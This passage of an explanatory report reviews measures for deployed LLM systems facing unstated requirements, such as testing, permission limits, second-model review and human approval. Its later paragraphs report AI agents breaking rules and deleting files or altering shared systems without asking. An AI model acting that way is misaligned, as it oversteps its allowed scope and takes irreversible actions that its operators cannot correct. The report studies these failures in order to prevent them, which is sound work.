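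In programming, models even did better with rewritten tasks than with the full descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in MBPP itself. For example, one test requires a function to return nothing for an empty string. A prompt can include that detail only if its writer knows about the test or has seen the solution.

The guidelines may be more useful in a deployed system's prompt, where the model can check each request against them before answering. With up to ten rounds of questions, this raised success by about 33 points on the incomplete programming tasks and 14 on school maths. Again, the questions went to a simulated user who had the correct answer, and a real customer may not know what the model needs.

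### Measures for deployed systems

An example is an easy way to convey a requirement a second time. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples, and Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. The evidence is good for programming problems, where removing the examples lowered scores, but nobody has tested directly whether an example makes up for a deleted requirement. Anthropic also warns that, for its newest models, examples of how to use a tool can limit the model to fewer approaches. Examples of the desired result, including an unusual case, are therefore safer than examples of the method.

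Strong evidence supports testing for unstated requirements as a way to find failures. Choosing test inputs deliberately greatly reduces the number of outputs a developer has to read. In the visa example, a developer who reads outputs at random needs 29, but one who tests only international trips needs five for the same chance of finding the omission. The difficulty is thinking of the requirement. Anthropic suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task and seeing whether they would be confused. This check resembles the human baseline that most deletion experiments lack, though Anthropic doesn't report how many gaps it finds.

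Developers should rerun these tests after every change of model or prompt. Yang and colleagues provide direct evidence for this, and the companies agree. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends reconsidering which instructions and safeguards a new model still needs. The tests also need enough outputs to distinguish a real change from chance. If compliance falls from 90% to 70%, a test with 20 outputs per version will show about four more failures, which could easily be chance. With 100 outputs per version, it will show about 20 more, which is unlikely to be chance.

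When software can check a requirement, the best protection is a limit enforced outside the prompt. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever its instructions leave out. In AM-Bench, agents broke a rule in 1.3% of runs even when their instructions were complete. Anthropic offers a feature that restricts a reply to a fixed structure. This feature can guarantee that the reply has a field for the visa rules, but not that the rules in it are correct. The case for such limits rests mostly on reasoning, because none of these studies compares systems with and without them.

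A second model can help with requirements that call for judgement and that ordinary software can't check. In the study of agents' replies, Jiang and colleagues found that merely telling the agent who would read the reply didn't help, but stating explicit requirements just before it wrote the reply reduced the failure rate from 52% to 43%. Having another model rewrite the reply under the same requirements reduced the rate to 36%, and people who compared the versions without knowing which was which confirmed the improvement. More than a third of the replies still failed, so a second model can't guarantee that a requirement is met either.

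The system should ask a person before it takes an action that nobody can undo, because agents in UnderSpecBench acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones. The benchmark had no approval step, though, so it didn't test how much approval would help. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.6 may delete files or change shared systems without asking, and supplies an instruction that requires confirmation. That instruction works only if the model recognises that an action is dangerous, so software that blocks particular commands until someone approves them is safer. OpenAI advises having the model finish all the reversible work first, so that the person approves a concrete result. An approver who can see which database the agent is about to delete may notice if it is the wrong one.
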